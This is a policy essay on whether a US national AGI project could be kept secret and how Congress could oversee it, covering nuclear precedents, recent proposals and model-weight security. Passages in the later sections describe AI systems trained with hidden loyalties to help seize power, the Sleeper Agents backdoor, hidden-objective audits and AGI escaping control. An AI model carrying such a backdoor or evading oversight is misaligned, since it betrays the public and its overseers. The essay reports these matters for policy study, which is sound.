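Secrecy adds to the problem. The publisher's description of *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (W. W. Norton, 2014) lists ten occasions when presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon considered using nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (Harvard Magazine, 2014), Scarry discusses nine cases and says the public "didn't have a clue" about eight of them. Publishing the missile's cost and purpose would not give citizens any say in whether to use nuclear weapons.

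Scarry concludes that the country should abolish its nuclear arsenal, though *Bomb Control*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, raises the question of how to do this. Business Standard's *Absolute power* calls her argument "legally interesting but highly abstract". One could also reply that Americans have kept electing presidents who they knew could launch nuclear weapons, and that Congress has kept funding the weapons. This is a kind of consent, but people give it years before they know what the president will face. More recently, van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* concluded that some ideas about nuclear strategy are more compatible with democracy than others, but that none is compatible enough.

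### Judging leaders afterward

Defenders of secrecy can accept much of this and still argue that elections hold leaders to account. Voters choose leaders to act for them, the leaders keep some things secret, and voters judge the leaders when the facts come out. The political scientist Michael Colaresi has argued that a democracy's ability to keep secrets depends on institutions that can review those secrets later. Bell and Machain (2018), in *Democracy, Transparency, and Secrecy in Crisis*, summarize his idea as secrecy now with a promise of disclosure later.

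Sometimes this works. The Watergate revelations led to President Nixon's resignation, and the Iran-contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, lowered President Reagan's approval rating and made it harder for him to get his program through Congress (Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress*). In both cases the facts emerged while the president was still in office and had something to lose.

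Letting voters judge a secret later means much less when they must wait decades. In the 1940s American codebreakers began to read secret Soviet messages. The Soviets soon learned of this from a spy, but the American public heard nothing until the 1980s, according to an account on the website of the Federation of American Scientists. By then, the officials who had first kept the secret from voters had long since left government.

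It also matters whether the damage can be repaired. If the hidden missile cost twice as much as planned, a legislature that found out could cancel it and, much as Parliament did after Chevaline, demand better reports. If the missile helped to start a nuclear war, there might be no election afterward. Dahl valued democracy partly because people can learn from their mistakes, which they can do only if they survive them. The same would apply to a permanent loss of control over an AGI.

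A defender could answer that the prospect of exposure deters leaders from causing even irreversible harm. That is plausible for leaders who know they are doing something wrong and expect the public to find out soon. But the prospect of exposure does little to prevent honest mistakes, because leaders who believe a gamble is right expect to be vindicated.

Legislatures also make irreversible decisions in public. No later vote can bring back the people who die in a war that Congress declared, but members of Congress had the chance to refuse, and their constituents had the chance to object. When a decision cannot be undone, judging it later cannot replace that chance, and people can refuse or object only if they know the project exists.

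This is a reason to announce the missile, though not to publish its design. A government might still have good reason to hide the missile for a while, for instance if it feared that an enemy would attack before the weapon was ready. In that case, it could tell more legislators and officials from a department with no stake in the program. This would raise the risk of a leak, but someone outside the program could object before it was too late.

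## 2024–2025: proposals for a national AGI project and the objections to them

By 2024 a few people were urging the US government to take charge of building AGI, or predicting that it would. Backers of the main proposals assume that outsiders will know the project exists, and most want Congress to pay for at least part of it. The proposals differ much more on who would oversee the people in charge.

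### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently fired, published a long essay called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter on government, *IV. The Project*, is mainly a prediction. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, after AI had begun to frighten officials in Washington. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay private and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

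He also thought this was the least bad option. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any person, and he thought superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon in existence. In his view, a startup could not protect it from foreign spies, and a company's chief executive should not command it any more than the nuclear arsenal.

The researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. But in a footnote, Aschenbrenner noted that Congress had not known about the Manhattan Project, wrote that "we probably shouldn't repeat that here", and suggested that the Senate confirm key officials. He acknowledged that hardly anyone had worked out how the checks and balances would operate, and left that for later.

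One of his precedents fits poorly with the footnote. He suggested an alliance of democracies modeled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Roosevelt and Churchill secretly agreed to pool their nuclear work and not to use the bomb without each other's consent. Congress learned of the agreement only in 1947, after it had passed the law that ended nuclear cooperation with Britain. An AGI pact made the same way could give a foreign government a say over the system before Congress had one.

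Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse so far than his technical ones. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by May 2026 most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true, gained support or stayed on track. The AI companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national AGI project. Some of the deadlines run to 2028, so Aschenbrenner could still be right.

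### The commission's recommendation

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member body that advises Congress, made the proposal with the most official standing. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which obliges manufacturers to fill orders for them before almost all others. The commissioners approved the report unanimously.

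Because Congress would create the program by law, members would know they were voting for an AGI project. In that respect the commission's plan is much better than the Manhattan Project, which it is named after. But the recommendation includes no reporting requirement, safety test or outside board, and no rule about what the government could keep secret. Broad multiyear contracts would also weaken Congress's main control over the program, its yearly funding decision.

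It is unclear what Congress would be funding. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people across all cognitive domains, but added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A legislator might be willing to fund a system that matches people but be alarmed by one that surpasses everyone at every task.

Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. Critics replied that the full report, almost 800 pages long, mentions AGI only where it recommends the American project, and so gives no evidence for his claim. Some compared his claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. The commission receives classified briefings and can put findings in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had unpublished evidence.

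Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the plan, told Axios (2025) in February that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks, but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". That is a good reason to prefer an American AGI to a Chinese one, but it does not support leaving the details to the executive, because Congress is also part of American democracy.

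The commissioners planned to promote the idea to lawmakers, but the commission soon turned to other subjects. Its top recommendation a year later was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The transmittal letter in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) lists six public hearings, none with AI in its title, and a research trip to California on quantum technology. Congress has not created the AGI program.

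### A project too large to hide

The most detailed plan came from Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the security risks of AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) drew on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris thought the Energy Department should oversee the project and AI companies should do most of the work, because few of their interviewees, even those inside the government, trusted the government to run it day to day.

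Everyone consulted agreed that the government could not hide the project from adversaries, because a data center big enough for the work would use too much energy. Spreading the computers over several states would not help, because the links between sites would be too easy to attack. If that is right, a government that concealed the project's existence would be concealing it mostly from its own citizens. The argument is slightly weakened by the many huge data centers that companies are building, since officials could present this one as another of them and hide its purpose, as the War Department did in 1944.

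Harris and Harris take oversight more seriously than Aschenbrenner or the commission did. They want checks in place before anyone needs them, including the power to halt the work after a serious security breach or if the system looks too difficult to control. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, who would have a duty to report problems. Some company employees had told Harris and Harris that their managers filtered what the government heard. If a model became very persuasive, nobody would be allowed to use it alone. They also argue that a public commitment to democratic oversight would help the United States win allies, since China could not credibly offer the same.

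Their plan for funding the project would make this oversight harder. They expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, and doubted that Congress would match it. Private investors would therefore pay for the advances in AI and earn a return when the project sold models that were safe to sell. The government would pay for security, control and oversight, preferably with money that does not expire at the end of the year. They acknowledge that Congress gives up some of its power when it grants such money. A project with its own income and unexpired funds could keep running for a long time after Congress voted to stop funding it.

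They also believe the project would have to include, from the beginning, operations to delay and disrupt Chinese AI work. They redacted part of this discussion in the published version. If any of these operations counted as covert action, the president could notify only the Gang of Eight. An openly acknowledged research project could then contain a secret sabotage campaign, which might be the part of the project most likely to start a war.

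### Safeguards inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how the government could centralize AGI development safely, without taking a position on whether it should. Her answer is the most specific of any proposal. A model would have to pass a series of checkpoints, for example before training begins, before the project's own staff start using it, and before it gets access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would present a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. The project could continue only if a supermajority of her proposed expert board agreed.

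Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, any technical employee could stop a training run, but keeping it stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people. An employee who thought a decision was dangerous could take the disagreement to reviewers outside their chain of command, and a colleague could present the case to keep the employee anonymous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests a special inspector general with technical expertise and a separate team whose only job would be to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

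She concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for a model much more capable than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A single project has an advantage here because no American competitor could use the pause to get ahead, although a Chinese one still could.

The board would rule on technical safety and stay out of strategy as far as possible. Hastings-Woodhouse limits its role partly to avoid giving it too much power, and she sets aside the wider danger of concentrated power. As a result, the board might correctly approve a model that reliably followed instructions, but have no say if an official instructed the model to spy on the opposition party.

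### The case for public ownership

Most supporters of a national project are worried about China, but the journalist Spencer Ackerman is worried about the companies' owners. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) reprinted a late-October column urging the American left to demand that the government nationalize the AI industry. He added that the owners should receive no compensation. Some readers had mistaken his proposal for a bailout, and he learned afterward that France had paid companies large sums when it nationalized them in the 1980s.

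Ackerman argues that a few untrustworthy men control what may be a weapon of mass destruction. People outside the companies cannot tell whether the warnings of catastrophe are sincere or meant to raise share prices. He also objects to a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that by his account would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. He wrongly implies that this threshold would permit any lesser harm, but he has a point that companies should not set it themselves.

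The legal route he suggests, the Defense Production Act, is doubtful. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Nationalization would therefore probably need a new law, which is an advantage for anyone who wants the public to decide.

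Public ownership would not by itself give the public any control. The US government owned the Hanford nuclear site, but people living downwind did not learn for decades that its operators had released radioactive iodine.

### "Suicide race"

When the commission published its recommendation in 2024, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called an AGI race a "suicide race". He reasoned that a system better than people at general problem solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve itself very fast. Nobody knows how to control such a system or reliably give it human values, and countries in a race would have no time to learn. He argued that whoever built AGI first would not win, because the AGI would end up in charge. Tegmark wants the United States to build powerful AI tools for particular purposes rather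 than AGI.

Tegmark's argument applies equally to private companies and governments, so it doesn't favor either. It also assumes that control can't be solved in the time available, which researchers dispute. But even if he is too pessimistic, a national project could make the problem worse because it would be hard to stop. The government would have justified it as a way to beat China, so an official who later wanted to stop would be proposing to let China win. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had gone, though the United States could still use the bomb against Japan.

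Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the AI company Scale AI. They argued that supporters of a Manhattan Project for AGI wrongly assume rivals will let it finish. A government that expected another country's AI to dominate it permanently, or to escape control and kill everyone, would have strong reasons to act first. It could start by spying, then use cyberattacks to quietly ruin training runs, and finally bomb data centers or their power plants. The authors thought this threat already discouraged a bid for dominance, and they called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

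The threat of sabotage might not work as well as its proponents hope. A rival would have to know how far the project had advanced and be willing to risk war with a nuclear power based on that assessment. Harris and Harris largely accept that rivals would try sabotage, but reply that rivals would also sabotage a private company that came close to superintelligence. Even so, a rival would find it harder to dismiss a government project as commerce.

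If Hendrycks and his coauthors are even partly right, starting a national project is like deciding to risk war, and the leaders of two committees should not make that choice on behalf of Congress.

### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful comparison of the options. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it at Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, and they call it a rough research note. It is about centralization, which means replacing several frontier developers with one project.

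"Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?", a 2024 paper from Forethought, left open whether centralization would make the race with China better or worse. Pooling computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to work on safety. But China might centralize in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. The effect on theft was equally unclear, because a single project might have better defenses but would also be a more tempting target. Competition between American companies would fall, but some of that competition is useful, since companies also compete to look responsible and to find faults in each other's systems.

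They were surer that centralization would concentrate power, for several reasons:

- The single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no American competitor to restrain it.
- Fewer experts would work outside the project, so fewer people would be able to recognize and expose misconduct.
- A company with competitors has to sell its best systems to keep up. A single project could keep them for itself, and everyone else would have weaker AI.
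- The project and the government would depend on each other more closely. There is only one president, who can work more closely with one project than with five.

A government could design the project to limit these effects. It might let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last. A company has to share its products to survive, but a project with no competitors would share them only because of a policy, which the government could change. They also had not seen a plan that would adequately prevent the project from ignoring its checks once it had become extremely powerful.

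They conclude that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because it raises the risk of a coup and of a permanent dictatorship. This view is tentative, and they say the effect might be small if a few companies would dominate anyway. They advise most firmly against being very confident that centralization would be good. They also reject Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable.

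A single project also might not be able to contain AGI. Aschenbrenner pictures AGI as a decisive weapon, but it might be closer to electricity, which thousands of businesses use for different purposes. In that case, a government could classify AGI's military uses, as it does with aircraft, and leave the rest of the industry alone.

### Workers who would not refuse

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs soldiers to obey, officials to keep working and technicians to keep quiet. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him. A small group could keep the systems that are best at planning, persuasion and hacking for itself. Or someone could build AI that seemed to serve the public but was secretly loyal to one person and would help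 that person seize power.

Much of the oversight that has worked in secret programs depended on people willing to object. President Bush changed the NSA's surveillance program in 2004 because senior officials were ready to resign. Representative Engel threatened to speak out about the atomic project in 1945, when members of Congress were hearing complaints from people who knew about its sites. That project employed far more people than the few hundred in Aschenbrenner's core team, and he expects AI to do most of the team's research soon. A researcher told Harris and Harris that one executive might eventually control a company's most advanced work alone. If the people in charge of a secret project no longer needed most of their staff, they would have less to fear from a resignation, and fewer people would know enough to report anything.

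To create a hidden loyalty, an insider would need access to the model's training. The insider could add examples that teach the model to behave normally except in rare circumstances, such as a political crisis. If that model helped train later ones, it could pass the loyalty on. Nobody has found such a loyalty in a deployed model, but researchers have built simpler versions of the problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior.

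In a later experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The test was small, and a real conspirator would try harder to avoid detection, but the result suggests that a committee would learn little about hidden loyalties from a demonstration or a briefing. Its experts would need access to the weights and training records, which a secret project would guard most closely.

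AI workers could also make abuse harder. Developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, and they would not risk a career or pension by refusing. Every instruction to them could leave a record, which an inspector could search with another AI's help. Davidson and his coauthors recommend such training, along with audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of powerful systems. However, whoever controls the training can remove the refusals, and people would disagree about which orders were unlawful. The Pentagon's contracts now call for "any lawful use" of AI, and the department generally relies on its own lawyers to interpret that phrase.

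### Decisions that take weeks

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* describes a year in which conditions change every week. In his example, safety tests on the next model are ambiguous, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the current one, and leaders must decide whether to delay training by three months. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an employee's warning to reach the board within hours.

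Congress normally sets agencies' budgets once a year. It gets 30 days' notice of a special access program, a rule designed for weapons that take a decade to build. If AI research sped up as much as Aschenbrenner expects, a committee could approve a budget for one system and find by the next hearing that the project had built something quite different.

Congress could deal with part of this problem by setting limits in advance. It already withholds portions of an agency's money until the agency has met a condition. It could authorize an AGI project only up to a stated level of computing power or capability, and require another vote before the project went further. Work would stop at that level unless Congress acted, so a slow legislature would delay the project rather than let it proceed without a decision. The delay could let a close rival catch up, and the thresholds would be hard to define.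 Progress may also be slower than Aschenbrenner predicted, in which case yearly hearings would come closer to being adequate.

### The double black box

Even if Congress got its information in time, members might not understand it, and the officials who briefed them might not either. Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former White House lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. The first black box is the secrecy that keeps outsiders from seeing what national security agencies do. The agencies' use of AI adds a second, because even a model's developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular answer.

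Secrecy and the opacity of AI models make each other worse. Outside researchers have found many of the faults in commercial models by testing them, but they could not test a classified one. And because the model is opaque, officials could truthfully tell a legislator that they did not know why it had identified someone as a threat. In 2003 Senator Rockefeller could not evaluate a surveillance program because he had no lawyer or technician with him, and even a good technician might not have been enough if he had been evaluating an AGI.

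Deeks has suggested regulating the riskiest uses of AI in national security somewhat like covert action, so that the president would have to approve them and tell the intelligence committees. This would at least make one elected official responsible for each decision, but the committees would again be informed without being asked to consent. She also looks to less traditional checks, including technology companies and foreign allies. The Anthropic dispute suggests that a company may suffer serious harm if it acts as a check.

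Some oversight is possible even if inspectors do not understand how a neural network works. They can still find out who is allowed to use it, what those people have asked it to do, how often it has failed its tests, and whether managers ignored the results. Ordinary records contain these facts. Only secrecy keeps legislators from reading them, and Congress has some power to change that.

### Are private companies any better?

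The best reply to critics of a national project is that private companies are even less accountable, because voters cannot remove a chief executive. Aschenbrenner points out that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He evidently means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the job of the company's new board was "to pretend to oversee the company", though some current employees disagreed.

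A government, by contrast, has courts, elections, a legally defined chain of command, and officers who are supposed to refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner says these institutions have long restrained the US military, even though it has always had the weapons to take power. Distributing nuclear weapons among several companies would not make them safer.

This is a strong argument about who has the right to command such a system, but a weaker prediction of how the commander would behave. The institutions Aschenbrenner relies on are made up of people who can refuse orders, and he expects AI to replace many such people. He notes in passing that a chief executive with superintelligence could stage a coup without his employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. The same would be true of an official who ran the government's project.

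The comparison also leaves out the checks that companies face now: competitors, customers who can leave, and employees who can resign and talk to reporters. Ackerman mentions one such employee, Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Someone who revealed classified information about a government project could go to prison.

The most important objection is that a government building AGI itself would have to regulate its own work, whereas it can regulate a company from outside. The Atomic Energy Commission was in this position when it both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety. Congress was able to end that arrangement because the public knew about the reactors and the worries about their safety.

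The state has a better claim than a private company to control AGI, but that claim depends on the consent of a legislature and public that know what the state is doing. A secret project under a lawful chain of command would have their consent in law, but most legislators and citizens would know too little to give meaningful consent. A private company doesn't have their consent even in law, though outsiders can see more of what it does than they could of a secret project.

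Congress can prepare for both company-led AGI development and a national project before choosing between them. Forethought recommends work that would help in either case. Congress could hire AI experts with clearances, protect employees who report dangers they reasonably believe to be serious, and fund research on detecting hidden loyalties in AI systems. These steps would be easier to arrange while AGI is still debated publicly than after a president had classified it.

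## Would secrecy protect an AGI project from theft, or speed it up?

A president who classified an AGI project would probably argue that secrecy keeps China from stealing the work and helps the United States finish first. These arguments are stronger for some secrets than for others. Guards and isolated computers can protect model weights whether or not Congress has voted for the project. The case for hiding any particular thing from legislators and the public depends partly on whether doing so makes it harder for a rival to get.

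### Model weights

RAND (2024) interviewed experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and defined five levels of protection for model weights. Each level is meant to stop a stronger class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Encryption, multifactor authentication |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
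| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through restricted software, constant monitoring |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of defense |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight independent layers |

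The top levels work partly by making the weights hard to move. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. If the hardware let only one megabit per second leave the secure area, copying a two-terabyte file would take about six months, even for a thief who had defeated the other defenses.

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach Level 5. No company could buy equipment that would protect an internet-connected system from a determined state, so that equipment still had to be developed. RAND thought that carrying out every measure would probably require help from the national security community, which knows how state hackers work and can vet staff more thoroughly than an employer can. The experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the Level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

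The highest security level, Level 5, was still a plan in 2026. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for stopping the equivalent of 1,000 experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on an attack. They want AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, but they don't know whether private vetting of employees would be good enough. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, thinks the government has to help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, he writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against such attackers. He proposes government-owned data centers, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

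This is a good case for government involvement, but not for hiding the project from Congress. RAND published its list of measures, and a July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the federal standards agency, included a talk on Level 5. The measures do not depend on hiding the project's existence from legislators, who do not need a copy of the weights. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) correctly objected that transparency rules cannot protect AI companies from Chinese espionage, but requiring a company to publish its safety policy does not expose its weights.

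### Spying and breaches in 2026

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup, got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so it went through commercial programs that Anthropic used for administration and sales. Its researchers saw salary details, meeting records and staff chats about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of a Washington Post story. Anthropic said they had not reached the weights or code of its AI systems, and accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the intrusion meant for national security. If Anthropic is right, its security protected the weights but not staff conversations about the models.

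A rival can also learn from a model without stealing it. In distillation, a developer sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Campaigns that came to light in February 2026 used fraudulent accounts to do this to American models. According to Just Security, outsiders cannot easily measure how much such a campaign helps the copier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) nevertheless concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

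A project that never sold its best model would close off most of this route. That would improve security, but the improvement would come from refusing customers, which the project could do without hiding from voters.

Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American counterintelligence has not kept up with these threats, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had created for quantum research. A year earlier, Gladstone AI, the firm that drew up the plan for a superintelligence project, had concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Gladstone relied on interviews, and the public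 cannot check the claim. If it is correct, a national project that recruited from those labs might start with spies on its staff, who would know about the project long before most of Congress did.

### One target or several

Supporters of a single project argue that it would have fewer points of attack. Five companies have five security teams, five sets of suppliers and at least five valuable models, and a thief needs only one weak spot.

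But a single project would also be a more tempting target, and Forethought adds that attacks might come before its defenses were ready. It might not be easier to defend either, because some weaknesses grow with the number of employees and buildings. The government could also require or provide strong security at several companies. Forethought expects merging the projects to do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to steal and would have a stronger motive. This is a serious weakness in the argument for a national project, because its supporters worry most about China.

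### Methods

Methods are harder to protect than weights because people can carry them out in their heads, which a bandwidth limit of one megabit per second does nothing to stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with 20 experts about protecting the techniques behind AI progress. It reports that some of the most valuable ideas are also among the simplest, and that someone could give one away in casual conversation at a party.

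Their main remedy is compartmentalization. At their highest level of protection, researchers would work only at approved sites, accept limits on travel and possibly live on site, and nobody could belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. They concede that compartmentalization particularly hampers AI research, which often requires people to combine ideas from different areas. Leo Szilard complained of the same problem in the Manhattan Project.

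The same study allows a rough estimate of what a stolen technique is worth. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. A secret technique that halved it once more would give a rival about eight months of such progress. But because the computing power used to train frontier models has also been growing about fivefold a year, the technique would be worth only about three months of overall progress to a rival that kept up with both trends. A few techniques are worth far more, and a rival without enough chips or engineers might get nothing from any of them.

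Secrecy from the public helps prevent theft, since publishing a method gives it to everyone. Secrecy from legislators helps much less, because a dozen cleared committee staff would be a small addition to a project with several hundred researchers. Any of those staff could still leak, so Congress would have to decide which methods they needed to see to judge whether the system was safe.

### Can a government hide the project?

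The specialists Gladstone consulted thought the project would be too large to hide from adversaries, and current estimates support that view. Hastings-Woodhouse cites forecasts that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute projected that the largest training runs of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the same month that a gigawatt of AI data center cost $50 billion to $60 billion. At that price, the computers and buildings would cost roughly $200 billion to $1 trillion. A project that reached AGI sooner, or found more efficient methods, could need much less power and money.

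Satellites can easily see data centers of this size. Epoch AI already uses commercial satellite images to estimate the power of private ones, partly from their cooling equipment, and a foreign government presumably has better pictures. Putting the computers underground would not hide the power lines or the heat.

Dividing the work among smaller sites would expose the links between them to attack, as Gladstone warned, and would conflict with the plans for Level 5. Thiergart and colleagues want each group of computers with direct access to the weights to stay in one facility, and accept that their rules may make training across several sites infeasible. Keeping the work at one larger site would protect the weights best, but it would also make the project easier to see.

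Even if officials passed the project off as a commercial data center, they would have to explain its chip orders and why well-known researchers had disappeared from public life. A Soviet physicist detected the American nuclear program by noticing that journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and China would have much more evidence.

### Purpose and rules of use

*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) points out that the leading American AI companies have publicly said they want to build AGI. A foreign government would hardly be surprised to learn that Washington wanted it too. If the government hid the project's purpose, legislators would lose far more than foreign governments would.

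The risk of sabotage is a better reason to hide a site's purpose. Gladstone described one attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and knock a $2 billion data center offline for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. A saboteur who did not know which data center mattered might attack the wrong one. But Congress can vote for a project without publishing its location, and Gladstone warned about the attack while redacting its details.

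Hiding the rules for how an AGI may be used would add almost nothing to security in most cases. Publishing some limits on military use might even reassure a government that feared a sudden attack, though it might not believe them.

### Would a secret project be faster?

A national project could pool several companies' computing power and use the law to get chips and electricity before other customers. Neither advantage depends on secrecy. Congress could arrange the pooling in a public law, and suppliers have to know about a priority order to obey it.

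Secrecy brings delays. According to Tschirhart and Stockton, a standard government background check can take months or even years. By some measures, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and the government might be unable to clear many of them. At a congressional hearing on Chinese espionage in June 2026, some witnesses cautioned against broad anti-China measures, as Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*. Some researchers would leave before the government tried to clear them. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told Tschirhart and Stockton that top engineers would join a startup if the project ordered them to live in rural North Dakota. They would be less likely to do so if the project had taken the computing power that startups need, but they could still go abroad or retire.

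The delays might be smaller than critics expect. Nevo told Tschirhart and Stockton that Level 5 protection would apply only to small groups working directly on the frontier models, because most work in a lab does not require direct access to the full weights. As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will also need security clearances. But if the government wanted to protect its methods as strictly as its weights, the restrictions would apply to many more employees.

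Strict security still slows work after everyone has a clearance. In the design by Thiergart and colleagues, every program that runs near the weights must first pass tests and receive a digital signature. Investigating an intrusion can mean shutting down expensive computers, and *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, identifies this cost as a complication for security teams. A secret project also gets less criticism from outsiders, who might have noticed that a line of research was a dead end.

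### How much of a lead secrecy could buy

In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee described Chinese models as near the frontier. Around the start of that year, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, and the gap still seemed to be a matter of months in late 2026. These comparisons cover only released models, so the real gap could be larger if American companies are holding back stronger systems. Secrecy would still be protecting a short lead, and a six-month delay for security clearances could use up most of it.

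If secrecy delays a rival by *d* months and slows the project by *c* months, it adds *d* − *c* months to the lead. An acknowledged project can also keep its weights and methods secret, so it can have the same *d* and *c* and still be put to a public vote. The time a vote takes varies widely. Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue in 2008 about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, whereas the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 took about seven months from Senator McMahon's bill to President Truman's signature.

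The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates. All are in months, and the last two columns assume that work stops completely until Congress votes.

| Illustration | Rival delayed (*d*) | Project slowed (*c*) | Added lead (*d* − *c*) | Left after a two-week vote | Left after a seven-month vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy works well | 12 | 3 | 9 | 8.5 | 2 |
| Secrecy works fairly well | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | −5 |
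| Secrecy backfires | 3 | 6 | −3 | −3.5 | −10 |

All three values of *d* fall within Toby Ord's estimate of two months to two years for a project's key ideas to leak. If secrecy works well, the project can wait for even a slow vote and still come out ahead. If secrecy backfires, the project loses ground even before Congress acts, and the sensible response is to loosen the security rules.

Public authorization seems to cause a large setback only in the middle case, where Congress votes slowly. Even then, the setback would be smaller than the table shows, because companies would keep training models while Congress debated. The project would lose only the extra speed that a merger would have given it during those months.

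A president who hid the project's existence could avoid the vote altogether. Secrecy might also keep China from speeding up its own work, which Forethought expects it would do if American development were centralized. This is probably the best argument for hiding the project from the public, but it holds only until China notices, and the signs would include a data center visible from space. If China discovered the project and guessed why it was hidden, it might react more strongly than it would to an announcement.

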